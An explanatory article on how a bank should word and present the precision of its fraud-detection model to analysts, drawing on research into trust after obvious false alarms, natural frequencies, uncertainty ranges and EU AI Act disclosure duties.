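Whatever figure the bank shows, its analyst will eventually see an *obvious false positive*, which is a false alarm that a user can recognise at a glance. An example is a fraud warning on rent that a customer has paid to the same landlord for six years. One such error might change her opinion of the model more than a dozen false alarms that she had to investigate would, so the bank should decide in advance what to tell her about it.

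### How soon one will appear

Suppose that 86 percent of a model's alerts are right, a far higher share than for the bank's model. The chance of at least one false alarm in ten independent alerts is then 1 − 0.86¹⁰, or 78 percent. If one in five false alarms is obvious, a user has a 25 percent chance of seeing an obvious one in her first ten alerts and a 76 percent chance in her first fifty.

At the bank's 1 percent base rate, the model raises 1,386 false alarms for every 10,000 payments. Even if only one in a hundred of these is obviously false, the analyst will see about 14, or roughly one for every hundred alerts. Obvious false alarms may also arrive together. If the landlord changes banks, the model might flag all his tenants' rent payments on the same morning.

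### How far one error should move a reasonable user

A simple way to work this out is to treat the stated figure as a number of alerts that the user has already seen. If she gives "86 percent" the weight of n alerts, then after one false alarm her estimate should be

new estimate = 0.86 × n / (n + 1)

If she gives the figure as much weight as 100 alerts, her estimate falls to 85 percent. If she gives it the weight of only five, her estimate falls to 72 percent. In both cases, about six correct alerts in a row bring her estimate back to 86 percent, because a model with that precision produces about six correct alerts for each wrong one.

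The right value of n depends on where the figure came from. If it is a supplier's result on somebody else's data, n may need to be small. If the bank got the figure by recently labelling 500 of its own alerts, n should be close to 500, and one more error should hardly matter.

A lower estimate doesn't necessarily change what the user should do. If a user's estimate started at 86 percent and she gave it only as much weight as five alerts, it would take 86 false alarms in a row to bring it below the bank's 4.8 percent minimum for checking an alert. It would take eight to bring it below the 33 percent minimum for freezing an account.

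This calculation treats all false alarms alike, but it may be reasonable to react more strongly to an obvious one. A mistake that no person would make suggests that the model doesn't detect what it is supposed to detect. Suppose a user thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the model is broken. A working model is right in 86 percent of its alerts and makes an absurd error in 1 percent. A broken model is right in 40 percent and makes an absurd error in 20 percent. An absurd error is 20 times as likely from a broken model, so seeing one lowers the odds that the model works from 19 to 1 to about even. The user's estimate of the chance that the next alert is right drops from 84 to 62 percent. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning is sound as long as absurd errors are much more common in models that don't work.

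An obvious false positive does not necessarily mean that a model's other alerts are unreliable. People and models find different things difficult, so a model that makes errors on cases a person finds easy may still do well on cases she finds hard. A fraud model that wrongly flags a rent payment may still be good at spotting a stolen card. Obvious false alarms also waste the least time, because users can dismiss them in seconds. A user who does so has more reason to act on the remaining alerts than the overall accuracy suggests. If 14 of 100 alerts are false and four of those are obvious, 86 of the remaining 96 are right, or about 90 percent.

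The disagreement is about whether payment types with more obvious errors also have more hidden ones, and the bank can check this in its labelled sample. Reviewers can mark each false alarm they recognised at a glance. If payment types with many obvious errors also have low precision among their other alerts, the analyst is right to treat an absurd alert as a warning about that payment type.

### What people do after seeing a model err

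Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments with 2,367 participants on whether people abandon a statistical model after seeing its mistakes. In three experiments, people used application data to predict business students' class percentile. In the other two, they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Before the main decision, some participants saw 10 or 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, some made their own forecasts and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus, except in one experiment, where the alternative to the model was another person's forecasts.

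The model was more accurate than people in every experiment, yet participants who had seen its forecasts chose it less often than those who had not. They did so even though 83 percent of those who saw both the model's and a person's forecasts had seen the model do better. Seeing a person's errors did not make participants significantly less likely to choose the person.

The table compares participants who saw both sets of forecasts with those who never saw the model's. It uses φ, calculated from the published tests, to show how strongly seeing the model's forecasts was linked to rejecting the model. A φ of 0 means no link, and 1 means that one fully determines the other. One experiment is missing because everyone in it saw both sets.

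| Experiment | People's average error, compared with the model's | φ, all participants | φ, leaving out those who saw the person do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, model or self | 15% larger | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Airline passengers, model or self | 97% larger | 0.12 | 0.09 (could be chance) |
| Airline passengers, larger repeat | 90% larger | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Students, model or another person | 15% larger | 0.23 | 0.15 |

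The effect was weaker where the model's lead was larger, but the airline experiments also used different participants, recruited online rather than in a laboratory.

Some loss of confidence was justified. In the first experiment, the model missed the students' true percentiles by an average of 23 points. If the students were spread evenly, someone who answered "50" every time would have missed by about 25. Participants who saw the model's forecasts learned that it was not very good, and their average confidence in it was 2.63 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts. But they misjudged their own ability. Their forecasts missed by about 27 points, yet their confidence in themselves was 2.66, almost the same as the 2.70 among people who had seen no forecasts.

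Dietvorst and colleagues measured a decision with money at stake, so their result is more informative than a trust rating. But their participants made a single all-or-nothing choice after a series of errors, none of them necessarily obvious. The bank's analyst can check each alert, so she doesn't have to choose between the model and her own judgment.

An earlier study, *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids* (Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson, 2006), looked more directly at errors that users find obvious. Participants searched for targets with the help of an imperfect aid. For some, the aid erred only on difficult cases, and for others it also got easy ones wrong. Those who saw the easy errors trusted the aid less, disagreed with it more on difficult cases and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects. The easy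 errors did harm because people applied what they had learned from them to the difficult cases, where they needed the help.

Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, found the same tendency with a simulated AI that named shapes or animals. Their 300 participants could easily tell whether it was right about a cat or a circle, but not about a markhor (a wild goat) or a shape the researchers had invented. People were more likely to agree with the AI on the next unfamiliar item if it had named a familiar one correctly. For shapes, the odds of agreement were 1.62 times as high after a correct answer as after an error; for animals, they were 1.56 times as high. If half of the participants agreed after an error, about 62 percent (shapes) or 61 percent (animals) would agree after a correct answer.

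Participants were reacting to more than the last item. The AI was right 80 percent of the time in the first and last ten images and 20 percent of the time in the middle ten, so a correct answer on a familiar item usually came during a stretch when the AI was mostly right. The analysis did not separate the effect of the last answer from the effect of the stretch. Participants were also right to judge the AI's accuracy on unfamiliar items by its accuracy on familiar ones, because the two rose and fell together. An analyst can't be sure that this is true of a fraud model.

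### Whether obvious errors count for more or are just easier to see

People may judge a model more harshly for obvious errors because they give each one extra weight, or because they notice more of them. Data from *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2022) help to separate these explanations. Participants saw 30 sentences in which shoppers described a laptop or a jacket, each labelled with one of the two products. Ten sentences were easy to classify ("lots of pockets and a hood"), ten were difficult and ten were practically impossible. Three invented classifiers each mislabelled eight sentences, so all were 73 percent accurate, but each made its errors on a different kind of sentence. Participants, 45 for each classifier, said whether they agreed with each label and then estimated how many had been correct.

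| Where the eight errors fell | Estimated accuracy | Labels that participants agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 66% | 64% |
| Difficult sentences | 73% | 79% |
| Impossible sentences | 78% | 86% |

Participants judged the classifier with obvious errors to be 12 points less accurate than the one whose errors nobody could be sure of. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that clear mistakes come to mind more easily when people form an overall judgement. The last column suggests a simpler explanation, which is that people may have judged accuracy by how often they agreed with the labels. They rejected nearly all of the wrong labels on easy sentences, but when the errors fell on impossible sentences, they agreed with 67 percent of the labels in that group, although only 20 percent were correct. If obvious errors were also easier to remember, the accuracy estimate for the classifier that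 made them should have been well below the share of its labels that people agreed with. It was slightly above that share, while the estimates for the other two classifiers were 6 and 8 points below.

An analyst who investigates her alerts will eventually learn about the subtle false alarms, so the gap between obvious and hidden errors may be smaller for her. It should be largest for users who accept or dismiss alerts without finding out what happened. The experiment measured participants' beliefs about the classifier's accuracy but not whether they went on to use it. Participants also didn't know whether a person or a machine had produced the labels.

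### One false alarm in fourteen images

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, tested the effect of a single false positive. They recruited 390 people online in September 2024 and kept the 364 who passed every attention check. They asked participants to imagine being military operators looking for threats in half of the conditions, and moderators protecting teenagers on social media in the other half. For each of 14 images, participants saw an AI's classification, said whether they agreed with it, and then saw the correct answer.

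In most groups, the AI classified one harmless image as dangerous. This false alarm was either severe or minor, according to ratings from another 117 people, and came at the first image, the last or a random point. The other groups saw no error. Two settings, two levels of severity and four timings (counting no error as one) made 16 groups of about 23 people. At the end, participants rated their agreement with twelve statements about the AI on a five-point scale. The table gives the average trust rating for both settings together.

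| Position of the false alarm | Severe | Minor |
|---|---|---|
| First image | 2.98 | 3.24 |
| Random position | 3.05 | 3.27 |
| Last image | 2.72 | 3.30 |
| No false alarm | 3.40 | 3.26 |

A minor false alarm had no visible effect on trust. A severe one lowered trust by about 0.3 points if it came first or at a random point, and by 0.6 if it came last, compared with the average of the two groups that saw no error. The 0.6-point drop is about one standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, there is about a 76 percent chance that a randomly chosen person who saw no error would trust the AI more than one who had just seen a severe false alarm. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

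The differences by severity (p = 0.039) and timing (p < 0.001) were statistically significant, as was the interaction between them (p = 0.005). The article reports an effect size (partial η²) of 0.04 for severity averaged over all timings, but the sums of squares in its appendix give about 0.012. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no error, severity and timing remained barely significant and the interaction was no longer significant (p = 0.08). The evidence that a severe error is especially damaging at the end is therefore only suggestive.

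The evidence that military users are less forgiving is weaker still. Trust after a late, severe error was 0.85 points lower than with no error in the military setting and 0.55 points lower in the social-media setting. Only the military drop was statistically significant, but both were large, and the difference between them could easily be chance with groups this small. The direct test of whether the setting changed the pattern was not significant (p = 0.58).

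It is also unclear why a late error should matter more. The simple formula above gives the same estimate for 13 right answers and one wrong one, whatever their order. A late error deserves extra weight only if the user suspects that the model has just become worse. Freel and colleagues point to recency bias, the tendency to give recent events too much weight, and to the lack of time for trust to recover. They also cite a robot experiment in which severe errors did more harm when they came at the beginning.

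An analyst who keeps working after a false alarm may regain some trust in the model as correct answers follow. Trust was 2.72 immediately after a severe false alarm and 2.98 when 13 correct answers had followed it, so those answers may have restored about two fifths of the lost trust. This is a rough estimate, because the 0.26 difference is only about twice its standard error.

All of these results are trust ratings. Some of the statements were about danger, such as whether it was risky to interact with the AI, so a severe error could lower the score without making people expect more errors. Severity also differs from obviousness, because a false alarm that has serious consequences if someone acts on it may be hard to recognise.

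### What to tell users beforehand

A warning can help by making an absurd error less surprising. In the earlier example, the user thought that a working model made such errors in 1 percent of its alerts, and her estimate fell to 62 percent after she saw one. If the true rate is 5 percent and the bank tells her so, a broken model is only four times as likely as a working one to make the same error, and her estimate falls only to 78 percent.

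Freel and colleagues told every participant that the AI "may not be perfect", so their experiment can't show whether a warning works. *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) offers some evidence. In that study, people distrusted even reliable aids after seeing them err, unless they were told why the aid might make mistakes. However, the explanation increased trust and reliance even when neither was warranted.

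A good warning should therefore also help the analyst notice when something is wrong. The bank could show her several obvious false alarms from its labelled sample, explain what triggered them where it knows, and tell her to expect about one like these in every hundred alerts. If she sees five in a hundred, she should report it, because that would happen by chance less than once in 200 batches of that size. The examples should be typical, because if the bank shows only understandable mistakes, the first absurd one will still surprise her.

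The bank doesn't need to warn analysts about some obvious false positives because it can remove them. If an analyst can quickly dismiss an alert on six years of identical rent payments, a simple rule can probably do so too. The bank should still check a sample of the alerts that the rule removes, since a fraudster could change the landlord's account details.

Giving users some control may also help. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a later article by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, reports that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them even slightly. The analyst, for example, could be allowed to propose a rule that mutes a recurring false alarm. But the finding concerns forecasts, and muting alerts can also hide real frauds.

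### What to say after an error

Pareek and colleagues also tested messages meant to restore trust. After the ten images on which the AI was right 20 percent of the time, one group saw no message and the others saw an apology, a denial of responsibility, a promise to do better or a notice that the underlying model had been updated. The AI's accuracy then returned to 80 percent for everyone. The table shows how much each group's final trust, on a seven-point scale, differed from that of the group with no message. The figures for apology, promise and denial are calculated from the published comparisons between messages.

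| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Apology | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Promise | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Denial | −0.2 | −0.3 |

The bad run had lowered trust by about 0.7 points, so the update notice had a large effect. Only the update notice clearly did better than no message. The apology did better than the denial, but its advantage over no message was not statistically significant. Some participants thought the denial was deceptive because they had seen the errors themselves.

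The update notice came just before a real improvement, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a company announces an update and the errors continue. It also compared the messages by trust ratings, not by how often people then followed the AI. The participants had seen eight errors in ten images, not one absurd alert among many correct ones.

The bank should announce an update only if it has made one and measured the result. Otherwise the announcement may raise the analyst's trust in a model that is no better than before. After a single error within the expected rate, an honest message would say that the alert was wrong, give the cause if the bank has found it, and say whether anything will change. Often nothing should change, because retuning the model to remove one embarrassing error could make it miss more frauds.

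### When the correction doesn't reach the person who acts

Most of this research is about whether an obvious error makes people trust a model too little, but people can also trust one too much. For example, in October 2025, an AI gun-detection system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, raised an alert on a student who was holding a crisp packet. The school district's security staff reviewed the alert, found no weapon and cancelled it. The principal, apparently unaware of the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's resource officer, who called the local police. Armed officers handcuffed and searched the student and found no gun.

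Security staff had checked the image and recognised the false alarm, but the police who acted on it were responding to a report of a possible weapon. An alert that is unlikely to be correct can justify looking at an image, but not sending armed officers to a student. Freezing an account likewise needs stronger evidence than checking a payment.

A cancellation should therefore go to everyone who received the alert, and the alert should show that it is no longer active. Anyone who passes the alert on should include the image and say whether somebody has checked it. Likewise, if the analyst at the bank clears a payment, the colleague who can freeze the customer's account has to see that before acting.

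## Wording an honest statement of precision

The bank has decided to give its analyst a precision figure and must now word it. At the 1 percent base rate, all five sentences below are true of its illustrative model, but each could mislead her about her alerts.

| True sentence | Measure | What the analyst might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "The model is right 86 percent of the time." | Accuracy | 86 in 100 alerts are frauds |
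| "It catches 86 percent of frauds." | Sensitivity | 86 in 100 alerts are frauds |
| "It flags only 14 percent of genuine payments." | False-positive rate | Only 14 in 100 alerts are false |
| "It is right about 99.8 percent of the payments it doesn't flag." | Share of unflagged payments that are genuine | The model is nearly perfect |
| "About 6 percent of its alerts are frauds." | Precision | The alerts aren't worth checking |

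The first three sentences describe the wrong group, because the analyst needs to know about payments that triggered an alert. The fourth sounds impressive mainly because 99 percent of payments are genuine. The fifth is the best starting point because it is about alerts. It still needs a comparison with the overall fraud rate, which is only 1 payment in 100, and an explanation of why alerts are worth checking.

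A sentence that starts with "Of every 100 alerts" is hard to misread. The word "accurate" is best avoided, even when the number is a precision. If 430 of 500 alerts were right, "the alerts are 86 percent accurate" is defensible, but somebody will eventually shorten it to "the model is 86 percent accurate", which is a different claim.

### Counts or percentages

Psychologists have found that most people do badly at working out a predictive value from a test's error rates when the rates are given as percentages. They do better with *natural frequencies*, which are counts that all come from one group of cases. For the bank, these would be: "Of 10,000 payments, 100 are frauds. The model flags 86 of the frauds and 1,386 of the genuine payments." The reader only has to divide 86 by the 1,472 flagged payments. If she were given the base rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate as percentages, she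 would need Bayes' theorem to get the same answer.

In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found that people reasoned correctly on 16 percent of problems stated as probabilities and 46 percent of those stated as natural frequencies. When they tested 48 doctors in *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* (1998), the figures were 10 and 46 percent. McDowell and Jacobs pooled 35 articles in *Meta-analysis of the effect of natural frequencies on Bayesian reasoning* (2017) and found that, on average, about 4 percent of answers were correct with probabilities and 24 percent with natural frequencies. The improvement was large, but about three quarters of answers were still wrong.

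The bank knows the precision, so it should state it rather than leave the calculation to its analyst. The experiments don't show that people understand "6 in 100 alerts" better than "6 percent of alerts", because both already give the answer. The practical advantage of a count is that the writer has to name the group, which is easy to leave out of a percentage.

Natural frequencies become more useful when the bank wants to give several figures together. "6 in 100 alerts are frauds" and "86 in 100 frauds raise an alert" look like natural frequencies, but the first hundred are alerts and the second hundred are frauds, and a hurried reader may confuse them. It is safer to start from one set of payments and split it, as in the example with 10,000.

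Counts can mislead too, because people focus too much on the count and too little on the total. Yamagishi (1997), in *When a 12.86% Mortality is More Dangerous than 24.14%*, found that people rated a cancer as riskier when it killed 1,286 people in 10,000 than when it killed 24.14 in 100. For the same reason, "1,386 false alarms" may sound worse than "94 in every 100 alerts". A bank that compares months or models should report each count out of the same total.

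### Right or wrong

"80 percent correct" and "20 percent wrong" contain the same information, but people may react to them differently. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested both wordings in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*. They asked 175 students to play doctors and decide whether tissue samples showed a disease. Each sample mixed dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. The students saw a recommendation from a fictitious AI for the first 60 samples, then judged 25 more without it.

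The AI was wrong on all ten samples with 40 percent dark cells and right on the other 50. Before starting, one group read that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80 percent were correct, and a third read no figure. The main question was how often people made the same mistake as the AI.

| | "20% wrong" | "80% correct" | No figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 64 | 52 | 59 |
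| Errors on the 40 percent samples, with the AI | 13% | 20% | 29% |
| Errors on the 40 percent samples, after the AI was switched off | 7% | 13% | 19% |
| Students' estimate of the AI's error rate | 27% | 35% | 22% |

The averages are in the order that Vicente and Matute predicted. They say in their abstract that emphasising the risk of errors reduced people's tendency to follow wrong advice more than emphasising accuracy did, but the statistical tests support this less strongly. When the researchers divided the 40 percent samples into three blocks of five, the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the uninformed group only in the second block (p = 0.022). The "80% correct" group did not differ significantly from the uninformed group in any block. But the two informed groups did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.997 in the second block).

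One wording can beat the control group while the other doesn't, even if both have the same effect, so somebody choosing between them needs the direct comparison. The 7-point gap between the wordings while the AI was on has a 95 percent interval of roughly −5 to 19 points, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. The result is consistent with "20% wrong" having a useful advantage or no advantage.

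Vicente and Matute also describe two earlier studies by Kim and Song (2020 and 2023), who compared "20% error rate", "80% accuracy" and no figure in a desert survival task. Compared with no figure, both wordings lowered trust and made people less likely to accept the AI's suggestions. Kim and Song found no difference between the two wordings. The tissue experiment fits that result better than its abstract suggests. Lacson and colleagues (2005), however, found that wording affected how people used an aid for spotting a letter among other letters. These three sets of results don't establish that one wording is better.

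The estimates in the last row of the table are odd. Students who saw no figure came closest to the AI's true error rate of 16.7 percent (which the researchers rounded to 20), while those who had read "80% correct" thought, on average, that 35 percent of the recommendations were wrong. Some of them may have entered the AI's accuracy instead of its error rate. If about one in six answered "80" and the rest were close to the other groups, the average would be about 35, and the answers would vary about as widely as they did. If so, the bank's staff could make the same mistake on a form that refers to accuracy in one place and errors in another.

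The simplest solution is to give both counts, as in "430 were right and 70 were false alarms." None of these experiments tested such a sentence, but at least the bank doesn't have to choose which count to emphasize.

### General warnings

Many products carry only a general warning that AI can make mistakes. Vicente and Matute tested such a warning in two more experiments with the same task, recruiting adults online. Everyone read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error. Some also read that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. The AI was again wrong on one kind of sample, this time the one with 60 percent dark cells.

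In the first experiment, with 198 people, those who had read the warning made the AI's mistake on about 17 percent of the relevant samples, compared with about 30 percent for those who hadn't. The second, with 243 people, included a group that worked without the AI. While the AI was on, the warning made almost no difference (32 percent with the warning, 35 percent without it), and people without the AI made errors on 4 percent of the same samples. Pooling the two experiments gives a reduction in errors of about 9 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 1 to 16.

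After the researchers switched the AI off in the second experiment, error rates were 15 percent for people who had read the warning, 24 percent for those who hadn't and 6 percent for those who had never used the AI. Only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the people who had worked alone, and Vicente and Matute conclude from this that the warning made people less likely to copy the AI's bias later. This argument is again indirect, since the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. A warning probably helps somewhat, but it doesn't replace a measured figure.

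The task was also unusually favourable to warnings, because people could do it almost perfectly alone. They lost nothing by ignoring the AI, and the warning did not noticeably increase their errors on the other samples. But if a warning makes the bank's analyst skip alerts, she will miss frauds that she has no other way of finding. Vicente and Matute cite Gaba and colleagues (2024), who found that a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was in fact fair. Vicente and Matute's advice to emphasise errors may suit users who follow a model too readily, but not an analyst whose alerts are mostly false and still worth checking.

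### One figure or several

The fictitious AI in these experiments was right on about 83 percent of samples. It would have been more informative to say that it was always right on five kinds of sample and always wrong on the sixth, because anyone who knew that could have followed it on the first five and ignored it on the sixth. The overall figure was true, but it didn't help the students decide which recommendations to doubt.

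Real models are rarely so neat, but the same problem arises. Suppose the bank's last 500 alerts included 400 about stolen cards, of which 384 were right (96 percent), and 100 about payments to a new recipient, of which 46 were right (46 percent). Overall, 430 were right, or 86 percent. An analyst who knows only the overall figure will trust the stolen-card alerts slightly too little and the new-recipient alerts far too much. If an action is justified only when an alert is more likely right than wrong, she would take it on every alert, even though fewer than half of the new-recipient alerts were right.

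*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) gives some idea of how much detail is useful. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and could look things up online. In the second stage, each of 2,000 people worked under several arrangements. When they knew only that about 65 percent of the statements were true, they classified 68.9 percent correctly. When they also saw an AI's exact probability for each statement, they classified 72.3 percent correctly. When they instead saw one of just three probabilities (24, 57 or 81 percent likely to be true), they classified 72.5 percent correctly, which is statistically indistinguishable from the result with exact probabilities.

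Three levels therefore gave nearly all of the benefit. The comparison isn't perfect for the bank, because people in the first arrangement had no AI signal about the statement in front of them, whereas the analyst always knows the model has raised an alert. But it suggests a few groups with clearly different precision are enough.

Splitting the precision figure by group can leave too few alerts in a group to tell the analyst much. If 17 of 20 alerts were right, for example, the confidence interval runs from 64 to 95 percent. A supplier can also quote only the best group. The bank should choose groups that its analyst can recognise on the screen, give the number of alerts behind each figure, and use the overall figure where a group is too small.

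### Showing uncertainty

The interval for 430 right alerts out of 500 runs from about 83 to 89 percent. A statistician will understand this, but the analyst may wonder what it has to do with her. She will see alerts in batches, so a range for the next batch may be more useful. For the next m alerts, after p of the last n were right, an approximate 95 percent range is

m × p ± 1.96 × √(m × p × (1 − p) × (1 + m/n))

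With p = 0.86, n = 500 and m = 100, the range is 86 ± 7.4, or about 79 to 93 correct alerts in the next 100. This range is wider than the interval for the model's precision because it also includes chance variation in those 100 alerts. So an analyst who finds 81 correct alerts in her next 100 has no reason to think the model has become worse.

The bank may worry that admitting uncertainty will undermine confidence in the figure. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this with 5,780 people, using news-style facts about subjects such as immigration. Stating the uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when it was in words rather than numbers. The study didn't test alerts, but its results give the bank little reason to hide the range.

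A range can look more reassuring than it should, because it applies to future alerts only if they resemble the past ones. The date and the model version should therefore appear beside it. Decimal places can also mislead, though less seriously. "86.0 percent" suggests a more exact measurement than 500 alerts can provide.

### What to say about misses

If the bank has checked only the model's alerts, the statement should say so. Otherwise, the analyst may assume that a model with 86 percent precision also catches 86 percent of frauds.

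If the bank has measured misses, it can express them in two ways. A manager can use "The model misses 14 of every 100 frauds" to see how much fraud gets through, and an analyst can use "About 1 in 600 payments without an alert is a fraud" to judge how safe it is to leave such a payment alone. Both describe the same 14 frauds, but the first sounds alarming and the second reassuring. A reader who sees only the second may conclude that the model hardly misses any fraud, so a statement for both readers needs to include both figures.

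There is little evidence on how people react to these sentences. Vicente and Matute examined whether the warning's effect depended on the AI's type of error. In the 198-person experiment, people copied 35 percent of the AI's false positives and 24 percent of its false negatives without a warning, and 15 and 19 percent with one. The drop was greater for false positives, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.11), and the larger experiment showed no sign of it. So there are no grounds yet for wording the two errors differently to get a stronger reaction.

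### Explaining the figure with an analogy

Perhaps users don't act on a percentage because they have no intuitive sense of what it means. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju tested this in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (2023). They had 281 people approve or reject loan applications, first alone and then with an AI's advice. One group saw only the advice. A second also read that the system was 75 percent accurate. A third read that figure and a comparison to the five-day weather forecast, the punctuality of French trains or the AstraZeneca vaccine's protection against Covid.

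Familiar comparisons made the figure easier to understand and had a limited effect on trust ratings, but they did not help people rely on the AI more appropriately or make better decisions. The plain figure also had no significant effect on reliance. A further study with 248 people, who each saw comparisons from different fields, led to the same conclusion.

The main study could have missed a small effect. He and colleagues chose the sample size to detect a factor that explains about 6 percent of the variation between people, which is as much as stated accuracy explained in the first speed-dating experiment. The 75 percent figure may also have been close to what people already assumed, as 60 and 70 percent seem to have been in that experiment.

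Another reason, He and colleagues suggest, is that people overestimate their own ability. In a pilot, 20 people working without advice got only 43 percent of the loan decisions right, so most would have done better by following a system that was right 75 percent of the time. People may have understood how accurate the system was and still thought they were better.

The fact-checking study supports this explanation. Of the statements that Agarwal and colleagues' participants called definitely false, 29 percent were true. The researchers estimated that removing people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting them to weigh the AI's information properly would raise it by only 0.1. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, however, radiologists judged their own information well but gave the AI's too little weight. A clearer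 figure for the AI may therefore help experienced staff more than it helps amateurs, who would probably benefit more from a record of their own results.

Analogies also carry unintended meanings. For example, a vaccine with 70 percent efficacy reduces cases by 70 percent compared with no vaccine, which isn't the same as being right 70 percent of the time. In a study by Barilli and colleagues that He and colleagues describe, analogies made people no better at telling a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 900, but made both seem less serious by about a point on a seven-point scale. The bank doesn't need an analogy, because "About 6 in 100 alerts are frauds" is already concrete and the analyst will soon have her own experience to compare it with.

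### Choosing words for their effect

A bank that knows how people respond to wording could use that knowledge to steer them. If analysts ignore too many alerts, for example, the bank might make each alert sound more certain than it is.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated the effect of this kind of exaggeration. Their participants gave the AI's assessments too little weight. A designer could try to compensate by reporting a statement as certainly true when the AI's estimate of its likelihood is 75 percent or more, and as certainly false when the estimate is 32 percent or less. If people kept responding to reported probabilities as before, they would get 74.7 percent of statements right. But they would eventually learn what "certain" meant, and their predicted accuracy would then fall to 73.3 percent. This is slightly below the 73.5 percent for honest probabilities, because people could no longer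 tell a 76 percent case from a 99 percent one.

These are predictions from a model of behaviour, not results from people who saw exaggerated figures. The final loss of 0.2 points is tiny, and the more important result is that the apparent gain disappears. The model also leaves out the harm to the bank if an analyst discovers the exaggeration and stops believing its other figures.

In the same study, the best disclosure policy depends on the designer's goal. If people make every decision and the goal is for them to be right, it is best to disclose the AI's full probability. If the goal is only for people to agree with the AI, it is better to reduce the probability to two signals, one for everything up to about 52 percent and one for everything above. People agree more readily when they can't see how uncertain the AI's prediction is. A bank that rewarded its managers for the share of alerts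 acted on would give them a reason to remove the distinction between urgent and low-priority alerts, even if analysts then caught fewer frauds.

Agarwal and colleagues assume that people respond only to the probability in a message, not its wording, so their research can't settle the choice between "right" and "wrong". The choice is also partly ethical. Any wording emphasizes something, so the bank can't avoid influencing its analyst, and it can honestly choose the true wording that leads to the best decisions. A reasonable test is whether the wording would still work if the bank told her why it chose it. "One caught fraud pays for twenty wasted checks" passes because she can verify the reason and agree with it, whereas an inflated probability fails because it works only if she doesn't know it is inflated.

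### Two statements to replace "86 percent accurate"

The first statement is for a system with high precision, where 430 of the last 500 alerts were right. All names, dates and numbers in both statements are illustrative.

> Of the last 500 alerts, 430 were right and 70 were false alarms. We expect about 79 to 93 of the next 100 to be right. Of the 400 stolen-card alerts, 384 were right, and of the 100 new-recipient alerts, 46 were right. The bank's fraud team checked all 500 alerts, which version 4.1 of the model raised between 1 April and 30 June 2026 on card payments by personal customers in the UK. We have not yet measured how many frauds the model misses.

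The second is for the rare-event system, where about 6 in 100 alerts are real and the model catches 86 in 100 frauds.

> In June 2026, version 4.1 of the model screened 10,000 card payments by personal customers in the UK. It raised 1,472 alerts, of which 86 were frauds and 1,386 were false alarms. About 6 in every 100 alerts are likely to be frauds, although a particular hundred may contain as few as 2 or as many as 11. We ask you to check every alert because catching one fraud saves as much as 20 wasted checks cost. The model missed 14 of the 100 frauds that month, so about 1 in 600 payments without an alert was a fraud. These figures come from the bank's fraud team and include every fraud that we or a customer had confirmed by 31 August 2026, but not frauds that nobody has noticed.

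In the second statement, every number comes from the same 10,000 payments, so the reader can see how the 6 and the 86 are related. Its last sentence matters because unnoticed frauds are probably more common among payments without an alert, so the true number of misses is likely higher than 14 and the true share of frauds caught is likely lower than 86 in 100. Even without that problem, 86 out of 100 has an interval of about 78 to 91 percent.

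Neither statement fits on an alert. The bank needs to show only the first line of one, or the sentence about 6 frauds in 100 from the other, along with the instruction to check. It can put the rest behind a link, but it shouldn't move the precision there and leave a more flattering number on the screen.

### What the law asks

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems classed as high-risk to declare the system's level of accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires those instructions to give the accuracy that the organisation using the system can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also describe performance for particular groups of people.

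The Act does not specify a metric, so a provider could declare "86 percent accuracy" and omit precision. However, a lower base rate in use than in testing is surely a foreseeable circumstance, and it makes alerts right less often. On a natural reading of Article 13, a provider that gave a figure from a test set in which half the cases were fraud, without mentioning this, would have left out information the buyer needs.

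These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as many medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

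The bank's model probably falls outside these duties, because the Act's list covers credit scoring but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Even where the duties apply, Articles 13 and 15 concern what the provider tells the organisation, not what the organisation shows on an employee's screen. Article 14 is more relevant to the person who handles the alerts because, as Vicente and Matute note, it requires a design that lets the people overseeing a system understand its strengths and limitations and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much.

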